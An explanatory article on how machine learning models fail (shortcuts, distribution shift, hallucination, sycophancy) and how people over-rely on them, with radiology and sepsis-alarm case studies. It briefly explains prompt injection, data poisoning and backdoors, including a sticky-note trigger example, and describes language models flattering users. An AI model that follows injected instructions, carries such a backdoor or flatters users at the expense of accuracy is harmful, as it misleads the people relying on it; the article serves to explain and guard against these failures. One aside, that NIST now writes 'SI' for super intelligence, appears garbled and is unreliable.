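# Weaknesses of machine learning systems and the human weaknesses that compound them

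## How learned systems fail and how people misjudge them

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting numerical parameters to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote by hand. Hospitals use models to flag patients who may be getting worse, police forces to match faces, and lawyers and programmers to draft text and code. Models make mistakes that ordinary software does not, and the usual safeguard is a person, such as a radiologist who also looks at the scan or a driver who can take the wheel. But people go along with a machine's suggestion, stop watching a system that has worked for months, or grow so tired of false alarms that they ignore a real one. Computer scientists study the machine's weaknesses and psychologists study the operator's, mostly in separate literatures, though many accidents involve both.

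### What a test score measures

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes how developers normally build a model. The developer chooses an untrained model, a collection of data and a training algorithm. In supervised learning, every item of data is labelled with the right answer, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 100" for a photograph of a road sign. The algorithm repeatedly runs the model on these examples, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the gap. Between rounds, the developer validates the model and, if performance stalls below the target, restarts training with new random values or different settings. The last step is a test on data that wasn't used in training, because a model could score well on data it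 had already seen by reproducing memorised answers.

No one ever defines a stop sign for the algorithm. It keeps whatever parameters reduce the error, so the model may rely on the red colour or the kind of street in the background if either appears with the label often enough. The developer cannot easily find out afterwards which cue the model uses. Berghoff and colleagues point out that people usually cannot understand the reasons for a model's predictions, even when it performs well.

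The test score is the share of right answers on a sample. A score of 95% on 10,000 test cases lies within about half a percentage point of the model's long-run rate, but only if future cases come from the same source as the sample. Developers commonly make a test set by setting aside a random part of the data they collected, so it contains the same cameras, towns, weather and accidental regularities as the rest. A high score is then good evidence about the training distribution, the range and mix of cases from which the data came, but it is no evidence of how the model handles snow-covered signs if the collection had none.

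A high average score can hide failures even on data from the training distribution. If one photograph in a hundred shows a sign at night, a model that gets every night photograph wrong can still score 99%. The labels may also be wrong. Berghoff and colleagues cite data sets with as many as 30% incorrect labels, and a test set from the same source has the same errors in the labels used to score the model.

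### Accidents

Machine failures divide by cause into accidents, in which nobody wanted the model to err, and attacks, in which somebody did.

A *shortcut* is a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a cue and the answer that holds in the training data but not in general. Suppose most of the stop signs in a training set have hedges behind them. Hedges then predict the label, and nothing in the training procedure favours the sign's octagonal shape over the hedge.

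*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on, as happens when a hospital buys a new scanner or a city redesigns its signs. Shift often exposes shortcuts. A model that recognizes stop signs by the hedges near them does no visible harm until stop signs appear without hedges. Shift can also hurt a model that has no shortcut, because its training data contained nothing like the new cases. A developer can fix this by adding examples of the new conditions, but fixing a shortcut requires examples in which the cue doesn't match the right answer, and the developer has to suspect the cue to collect them.

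Two more kinds of accident are specific to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the internet. They then tune it on example answers written by people and on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. Hallucinations are unsurprising because the first stage of training rewards likely text, and a well-formed case name and docket number are likely text whether or not any court heard the case. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. If people prefer agreement, tuning a model on their preferences will make it drift towards agreement.

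Hallucination and sycophancy both make errors harder to catch. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that hallucinations use the same fluent and often confident language as true statements, so readers can't detect them by style. The paper adds that sycophancy reinforces what users already believe, which discourages them from checking.

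How hard a task seems to people is a poor guide to whether a model will fail at it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the leading systems of February 2026 as "jagged" because they answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science yet struggled to count the objects in an image. Specific examples like these go out of date within months, but a supervisor still can't assume that a model that succeeds at a hard task will succeed at an easier one.

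### Attacks

For deliberate failures the standard classification comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrote the current final edition, dated March 2025. They expressly leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, so their scheme covers attacks and nothing else. A successor is on its way: NIST (2026) released a draft on 9 November, open for comment until 18 December, that concentrates on attacks against agents, meaning systems in which a model takes actions as well as producing text. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition had "AI".)

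Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and what the attacker wants, controls and knows. An attacker may want to make the system give wrong outputs (an integrity violation), make it unusable (an availability breakdown), extract private information from it (a privacy compromise) or, if the system generates content, bypass the owner's restrictions on its use. The attacker's knowledge ranges from everything about the model, in "white-box" attacks, to only what they can learn by sending it queries, in "black-box" attacks.

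| Attack | Name in the NIST scheme | When the attacker acts | What the attacker controls | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example: an input altered or chosen on purpose to make a model err | Evasion | In use | The input | Wrong outputs |
| Data poisoning: planting material in training data to change the model's behaviour | Data poisoning | In training | Part of the training data | Wrong outputs, or a model too poor to use |
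| Backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger | Backdoor poisoning | In training, then again in use | Part of the training data, and later the input | Wrong outputs on demand |
| Prompt injection: instructions hidden in material a language model reads, which it follows as if its user had given them | Indirect prompt injection | In use | A web page, email or document | Wrong outputs, leaked data or disrupted service |

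The word "indirect" in the NIST name means that a third party wrote the hostile text and the user is a victim, whereas in a direct prompting attack the user is the attacker and types the text.

Attackers can also extract private training data, such as medical records, by querying a model until it reproduces them. Differential privacy, a family of methods that limits how much a model's outputs can reveal about any one record, protects against several such attacks but usually makes the model less accurate.

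Attacks and accidents often exploit the same weakness. If a model relies on a cue that people do not use, weather or a new camera may disturb that cue by chance, and an attacker may disturb it on purpose. A model that errs on one input in ten thousand may be good enough for many jobs when errors are accidental. But an attacker looks for that one input and submits it every time, so the average error rate is almost no guide to safety. A backdoor does not affect the measured average at all, because the test set contains only ordinary inputs. In an illustration by Berghoff and colleagues, a poisoned model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed limit of 100.

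Defences for machine learning systems come without guarantees. Developers adopt most of them because they seem to work in practice, and a new attack technique can defeat them. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use.

### What people do with a machine's answer

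*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is acting on the system's wrong advice. For example, a nurse might give a dose recommended by prescription-checking software even though the chart shows that the patient is a small child and the dose is far too high. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the software fails to warn of a dangerous combination of drugs and the nurse does not look for one. Omissions are harder to study from records because a warning that never appeared is not recorded.

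*Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. A complacent operator does not look at the contrary evidence, while someone with automation bias may see it but give it too little weight. *Anchoring* is the influence of a first figure or suggestion on a later judgement. A doctor who would have estimated a risk of 30% without a score may see a score of 80%, think it too high, and settle on 65%. Anchoring can therefore distort people's judgement even when they believe they are disagreeing with the machine.

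*Over-reliance* means following a machine when it is wrong, for whatever psychological reason. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it is a behaviour, not a feeling. Trust makes reliance more likely, but people also rely on tools they half distrust because doing so saves time or effort. Users may therefore say in a survey that they are sceptical of a system and still not check it. Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for over-reliance in 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database and found that it made up a sustained share of incidents from 2015 to 2025. The count is rough because three language models did the labelling, which one of the researchers then validated, and because the database holds only what somebody chose to report.

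The opposite fault is *under-reliance*, ignoring a machine when it is right. One form is what psychologists call algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an accurate system, for instance after seeing it make mistakes. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes examples of both faults. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for about a day before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) reports that operators often both over-rely and under-rely on automation. A remedy that only lowers trust across the board will therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

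### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of this vocabulary goes back to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use automation. They define *misuse* as over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. It is more likely when workload is heavy, when the machine is consistently reliable, and when displays do not make the machine's current state obvious. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often forget how rare a condition is when they set an alarm's threshold. If only one patient in a thousand has the condition, even a detector that seldom errs on healthy patients will mostly go off for healthy patients, because there are so many of them, and staff will learn to ignore it.

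*Abuse* here means that designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever the automation does not. The term does not imply malice. Parasuraman and Riley hold that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, which makes designers and managers partly to blame for those errors. For example, a nurse who silences an alarm has disused it, but someone else chose the threshold and decided how many alarms one nurse should answer.

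In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why the job automation leaves to people tends to be a bad one. She wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates everything that can be specified. In practice, the operator is left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and people do both badly.

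Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and then swings back and forth around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Taking over also requires knowing the plant's current state. Operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. The automatic system also hands over control when something has gone wrong, so the work then requires more skill than usual.

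Bainbridge argued from wartime and post-war vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. "Cannot" is a little strong, since people in such experiments miss a growing share of signals rather than all of them. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Managers ask operators to keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the related point that someone monitoring a system without the skills of the job would not know what to look for.

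Bainbridge's deepest objection is that the company installs the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether its decisions are acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". A better machine does not remove the difficulty. The most successful systems may require the greatest investment in training operators, because they so rarely need human intervention.

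Bainbridge's argument came from process control, included few measurements of her own, and needs adjustment before it applies to learned models. Learned models make the problem she described worse in some ways. She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but a hallucination in faultless prose is hard to notice. The control systems she had in mind also followed rules that an engineer could look up, while a model's parameters offer no such rules to check against. However, checking a model's output can be far easier than the task she described. A lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists in a minute, with no emergency to manage. When people skip a check that easy, lost skill and lack of time explain little, and automation bias or misplaced trust is a more likely explanation.

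### The accuracy of a person and a machine together

Simple arithmetic connects the two sides. Suppose that a machine gives an answer on every case and a person, having seen it, makes the final decision. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *q1* the person's accuracy on cases where the machine is right, and *q0* the person's accuracy on cases where the machine is wrong. Every case is of one sort or the other, so

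**team accuracy = a × q1 + (1 − a) × q0**

The *correction rate*, *q0*, is the share of the machine's errors on which the person still gives the right answer. Someone who always follows the machine has *q1* = 1 and *q0* = 0, so the team is exactly as accurate as the machine alone. Over-reliance lowers *q0*, and under-reliance lowers *q1*. The formula also covers a person working without the machine if *q1* and *q0* are that person's accuracy on the cases the machine would have got right and wrong, respectively.

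In an example with invented numbers, a person working alone is right on 88% of the cases the machine would get right and 60% of the cases it would get wrong, which tend to be harder for people too. When the person can see the machine's answer, their accuracy rises to 98% on the first group and falls to 25% on the second.

| Machine's accuracy (a) | Person alone (q1 = 0.88, q0 = 0.60) | Person with the machine (q1 = 0.98, q0 = 0.25) | Effect of the aid |
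|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 85.2% | 90.7% | +5.5 points |
| 0.78 (break-even) | 81.8% | 81.8% | none |
| 0.60 | 76.8% | 68.8% | −8.0 points |
| 0 | 60.0% | 25.0% | −35.0 points |

At 90% accuracy the machine is worth having, although the person adds less than a percentage point to what it would achieve alone. When conditions change and its accuracy drops to 60%, the person does worse with the machine than without it, despite having the same skills and habits.

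The aid adds 0.10 to the person's accuracy when the machine is right and takes away 0.35 when it is wrong. If a is the machine's accuracy, the aid breaks even when a × 0.10 = (1 − a) × 0.35, which gives a = 0.35 / 0.45, or about 0.78. In general, the break-even accuracy is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so the more completely people defer, the better the machine has to be before it helps them. A hospital that buys the system because of a 90% test score knows that it was above 0.78 on the developer's data, but not whether it is above 0.78 on the hospital's own patients.

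The bottom row of the table describes an attack. An attacker who can choose the cases will choose ones the machine gets wrong, and the team will get those right only as often as its human members correct the machine.

The example holds *q1* and *q0* fixed while *a* falls, but real people may adapt. If the machine's errors are glaring, users will grow wary and correct more of them, perhaps rejecting more good advice as well, but they can't adapt this way if the errors look just like its successes. The change in conditions may also produce errors on cases that people find easy, such as images from a new camera that only the machine misreads. A person working alone would then be right on more than 60% of the cases the machine gets wrong, and deferring to the machine would do more harm than the table shows. The formula also weights all mistakes equally, so if a missed tumour is far worse than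 a needless biopsy, it must be applied separately to patients with the disease and patients without it.

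## Medical image classifiers that learned the wrong cue, and the radiologists who followed wrong advice

In pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. The only sign on a chest X-ray may be a thin line where the edge of the lung has come away from the ribs. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. A developer who takes training X-rays from a hospital's archive will therefore get many labelled "collapsed lung" in which the patient already has a drain.

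### How a chest drain becomes a diagnosis

Training lowers the average error over the whole collection of films in many small steps. A cue that is easy to detect and appears in many of the sick patients' films reduces the error quickly, so the model comes to depend on it early. Once the model classifies a film correctly and with confidence, that film adds little to the error. Later steps then have little left to correct, and the model may never give much weight to a fainter sign of the disease.

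In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chest X-rays, half are from patients with a collapsed lung. A chest drain appears in 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung and in 1% of the others, where it was placed for another reason.

| Patients | Films | Films the rule "drain means collapsed lung" gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain in place | 400 | 400 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain yet | 100 | 0 |
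| No collapsed lung, drain in place | 5 | 0 |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 495 | 495 |
| All | 1,000 | 895 (89.5%) |

If a model using only the lung's edge could reach just 85% accuracy, because the line is so faint, training would favour the drain. A model can use both cues, and many probably do to some degree. But once a model classifies 895 films correctly using the drain, only the other 105 push its parameters towards other cues. A test on held-out films from the same archive would confirm the 89.5% accuracy. A bigger archive from the same wards would have the same proportions, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) warns that adding data does not necessarily help.

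The 100 patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, because whoever put in a drain already knew about the collapsed lung. The rule misses all 100, so they will be diagnosed only if a doctor overrules the machine.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) made an early large measurement of a shortcut in radiology. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

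A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai films together had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those two sources and 0.815 on films from Indiana. The same model reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone.

The model did better on the mixture than on either part because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH films. In the mixture, most pairs of one sick and one healthy patient consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. Giving every Mount Sinai film a higher score ranks all those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues found that a rule using only the hospital's name had an AUC of 0.861.

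The model was not given the hospital's name, but the hospital could be identified from the films. The researchers trained a second model to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place on the film to show left or right, because its style differed between hospitals. Most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital even without the marker, perhaps because hospitals took, processed or compressed their films differently.

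To test more directly whether the pneumonia model used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With 5% pneumonia at both, the AUC was 0.739 on films from the training hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A stronger link between hospital and disease therefore made the model appear more accurate at the training hospitals but perform worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 films there showed pneumonia, but the rise at the training hospitals is far too large to be due to chance.

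A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a model distinguished portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake in 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed these differences only when they later looked through the films by hand.

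### COVID-19 and the limits of outside testing

In 2020 several groups announced models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many had taken positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model, using 408 positive X-rays that volunteers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and negative X-rays from the NIH collection. The model did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. A model trained on the Spanish X-rays and tested on the first collection showed a similar drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

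The researchers edited films to find out what the model used. They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative film. The negative film's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive film's fell by 5.63. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most a handful changed the output as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the film, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds.

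The usual safeguard is to test a model at a hospital that contributed no training data. This exposes cues that vary between hospitals, such as the style of a marker, but it can miss cues that are the same everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found the difference in patients' positioning in both of their collections, so some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data may also have come from a shortcut. Zech and colleagues had given chest drains as an example of the same problem. Hospitals worldwide treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that detects drains could pass outside tests at many hospitals and still fail on untreated patients in an emergency department.

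Many developers do not even report testing their models on outside data. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* and could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%).

### Finding and removing shortcuts

The studies in that review start from a foundation model, which its developers have trained on a large, varied dataset so that others can adapt it to many tasks. The limited evidence from 2026 gives little reason to expect that this broad training makes a classifier less dependent on any one hospital's practices.

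In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of chest drains on a classifier. They trained a simple classifier on the output of RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest films, using 1,152 films. Half showed a collapsed lung with a drain and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. The test set had 25 patients for each of the four combinations of lung and drain. Accuracy on the worst of these groups was 33.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Worst-group accuracy was 56.0% when they trained the same classifier on films in which drains were equally common among patients with and without a collapsed lung.

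Hospital signatures in foundation models are harder to judge. The nearest result comes from *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026), which studied general-purpose image models first trained on ordinary photographs. An attention head is a component that sets how much each part of an image contributes to the next stage of processing. In one model, a single head out of 144 concentrated on the text in the corner of the film in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. After the whole model was trained further on chest films, the head still focused on the text in 121 of the 123 affected films. But disabling that head in a diagnostic classifier changed diagnoses no more often on the affected films than on the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the text also reaches the output by other routes, though the result fits equally well with a classifier that did not depend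 on the text at all.

When developers know which misleading cue a model may learn, a simple repair can fix much of the problem. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained a model to detect fluid around the lung on films in which 95% of the patients with fluid were men and 95% of those without it were women. Its AUC was 0.79 on ordinary test films and 0.46 on films where the link was reversed. Rebalancing the training data, by using the rarer combinations more often, raised the second figure to 0.84. Adding a method that separates information about sex from information about disease inside the model raised it only to 0.85. Rebalancing requires a record of the cue for every film, and hospitals record a patient's sex but usually not the shape of the left-right marker.

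Finding cues that nobody has listed is harder. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes detectors that each respond to one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate sick patients' films from healthy patients' films by that cue alone, the collection contains a shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection that computer scientists had assembled, and none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This method can only find kinds of cue that somebody has built a detector for.

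Fel and colleagues tried to find spurious cues without a list. They broke RAD-DINO's internal representation of a film into thousands of separate features and kept the 120 that best separated sick from healthy patients. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then scored how likely each one was to be a spurious cue. The high-scoring features included drains, the leads of heart monitors, and text at the edge of the film. Several variants that penalised the classifier for depending on such features matched or beat the 56.0% that balanced training achieved on the worst group, though 56.0% is still poor. The method did not need labels showing which films had drains, but it used 600 additional films that the researchers had balanced for drains and disease. A developer who did not suspect the drain would have no such set.

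### What radiologists do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well radiologists resist wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale, which runs from 1 for nothing abnormal to 5 for almost certain cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

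When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers were correct on 19.8% of mammograms, the moderately experienced on 24.8% and the very experienced on 45.5%. These last three figures are the correction rates in the formula for team accuracy. With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, the groups were correct on roughly 62%, 63% and 70% of mammograms overall, while a reader who copied every suggestion would have been correct on 70%.

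The experiment has several limits. It used no real AI system. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* calls the system "purported". The researchers chose the errors themselves, and real errors may be easier or harder to notice. The 30% error rate is also far higher than a hospital would accept. With one wrong suggestion in 20, and the same correction rates, even the inexperienced group would be right about 77% of the time. However, readers who meet frequent errors have more chances to grow suspicious, so they might correct a smaller share of errors from a system that seldom fails. The experiment compared mammograms with right and wrong advice, so it does not show how the same readers would have graded the 12 mammograms without advice. Also, a reader who is one grade out has not necessarily missed a cancer.

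Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, compared mammogram reading with and without a commercial AI product. Three radiologists at Swedish hospitals read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first unaided and then, at least six weeks later, with the AI's scores and marks. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers catch, fell from 81% to 75%. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom they correctly clear, rose from 67% to 86%. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught before and caught 16 that they had missed before.

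With the AI's output, the readers correctly classified 80% of women, up from 74%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many needless recalls one would accept to avoid a missed cancer. The researchers used a threshold from an earlier study, which had matched the AI's specificity to that of the average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Seeing the AI's output moved the readers towards its balance of misses and false alarms. Nearly all the changes were withdrawn suspicions. One reader withdrew 102 and added four.

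Those missed cancers are errors of omission, and an eye-tracking study suggests how they happen. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark the cancer, and they looked at those cases less often and for less time. This looks more like complacency than a decision to defer to the AI after weighing the evidence.

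Experience made more difference in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists checked 20 scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with commercial detection software and once without. On ten of the scans, the software had wrongly marked an aneurysm, for example at a normal loop in a vessel.

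| Readers (three in each group) | Called the falsely marked vessel normal, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false alarms led the inexperienced readers to recommend 21 follow-up scans instead of nine. The alarms did not sway the very experienced readers, whereas their counterparts in the mammography experiment had followed most of the wrong suggestions. With only three readers in a group, the difference may be luck. It may also be that the software's marks were easier to check than a suggested BI-RADS grade, because each mark pointed to a particular vessel that a specialist could inspect and recognise as a harmless loop.

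The software also helped the inexperienced readers, whose sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, and every group read faster. The study could not measure what happens when the software misses an aneurysm, because it included no such scans. Many readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the product to miss very little, and they worried little about misses. Two said that they would feel obliged to follow up a mark they did not believe in, for fear of legal trouble, a pressure that greater skill would not remove.

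### The screening trial in which AI support helped

Laboratory studies include extra errors so that researchers can measure how people respond to them. Trials are needed to show whether AI support does more good than harm in practice, and the results of the largest in breast screening favoured AI support. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, summarises the results of that trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each examination for risk, and most women with lower scores had one reader instead of two.

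| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Reading workload fell by 44%. The second row is the best check on errors of omission. If radiologists had been missing cancers whenever the software gave a low score, more cancers should have surfaced before the next screening. Slightly fewer did, though chance could explain the difference. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

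The results of MASAI and the mammography experiments are compatible. The software may have been right often enough on Swedish mammograms to help overall, even if readers corrected few of its mistakes. That could change with a new scanner or a different population. Sánchez also reports that a trial of doctors using a chatbot for open-ended diagnosis showed no such benefit.

### Why the output does not reveal a shortcut

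Suppose that one model detects collapsed lungs by the lung's edge and another by the chest drain used to treat them. Both models report a collapsed lung when a patient has a visible lung edge and a drain, and neither reports one in a healthy patient without a drain, so the radiologist agrees with both. After months of such agreement, the radiologist has good reason to trust either model. The models differ mainly on patients whose collapsed lungs haven't been treated. The second model reports nothing for these patients, just as it does for hundreds of healthy people a week.

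Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. This may help when a model's output is uncertain. But if the model has learned a shortcut, the probability reflects how clearly the cue is present, so a plainly visible drain can produce a high probability.

A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the output, seems better suited to the job, but a radiologist could still misread it. DeGrave and colleagues used similar maps to discover that their model depended on markers and shoulders, but they were looking for shortcuts across many films and confirmed their suspicions by editing the images. A radiologist has one film and little time. A drain also runs across the chest close to the collapsed lung, so a bright patch there could make it look as if the model had detected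 the collapse itself.

Experiments with readers give little support to the idea that heat maps protect against wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists on 15 mammography examinations, with wrong suggestions for 8 of the 30 breasts. Some readers got only the suggestion, some also got a heat map, and some got both plus a list of the features behind the suggestion. The wrong suggestions swayed readers in all three groups. Short videos about the strengths or failings of AI made little difference either. However, a senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand, marking the areas most likely to look diseased. These maps could never have highlighted a hospital's marker in the corner of an image, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether a real heat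 map would expose a shortcut.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands, first alone, then with a heat map from a real model, then with the model's diagnosis and confidence. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the model was wrong, and not for students reading abnormal X-rays.

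The model in that experiment had done well on its own test set but got only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital right. Those readers therefore faced a real failure under distribution shift, though nobody established whether a shortcut caused it. A 2023 trial in *JAMA* by Jabbour and colleagues came closer to studying flawed models and misled readers together. It gave clinicians written cases with advice from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. No published study appears to have traced the effects of a shortcut that a model learned on its own from training data, first on a reader and then on a patient.

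## A hospital sepsis alarm that missed patients and wore out its users

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. More than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and at least 350,000 adults with sepsis die in hospital or leave for hospice care, according to *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022). Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other possible causes.

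In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds patients' records at more than half of US hospitals, released a model intended to give earlier warning. The Epic Sepsis Model multiplied each input from the patient's record by a weight and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic had fitted the weights to more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, Healthcare Innovation reported. At a hospital that the journalist Aquino described in 2019, the software recalculated the score every 15 minutes. A score of 6 in the emergency department, or 8 on a ward, opened a pop-up on the clinician's screen. The clinician then had to open a set of sepsis orders or record a reason not to, such as that treatment had already begun.

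Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although nobody outside Epic had published a test of it, as the Pew Charitable Trusts point out in *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

### The first outside test

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published that test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The following counts are for an alarm set at a score of 6.

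| Hospital stays | Alarm | No alarm | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| All | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Doctors had often noticed the 1,709 patients with sepsis it missed, and Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of them still received antibiotics in time. In total, about 870 patients with sepsis, flagged or not, did not get timely antibiotics. The model flagged 183 of them, and staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one of these 183.

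*Positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are right. It follows by Bayes' rule from the prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease), the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate among patients without the disease.

**positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))**

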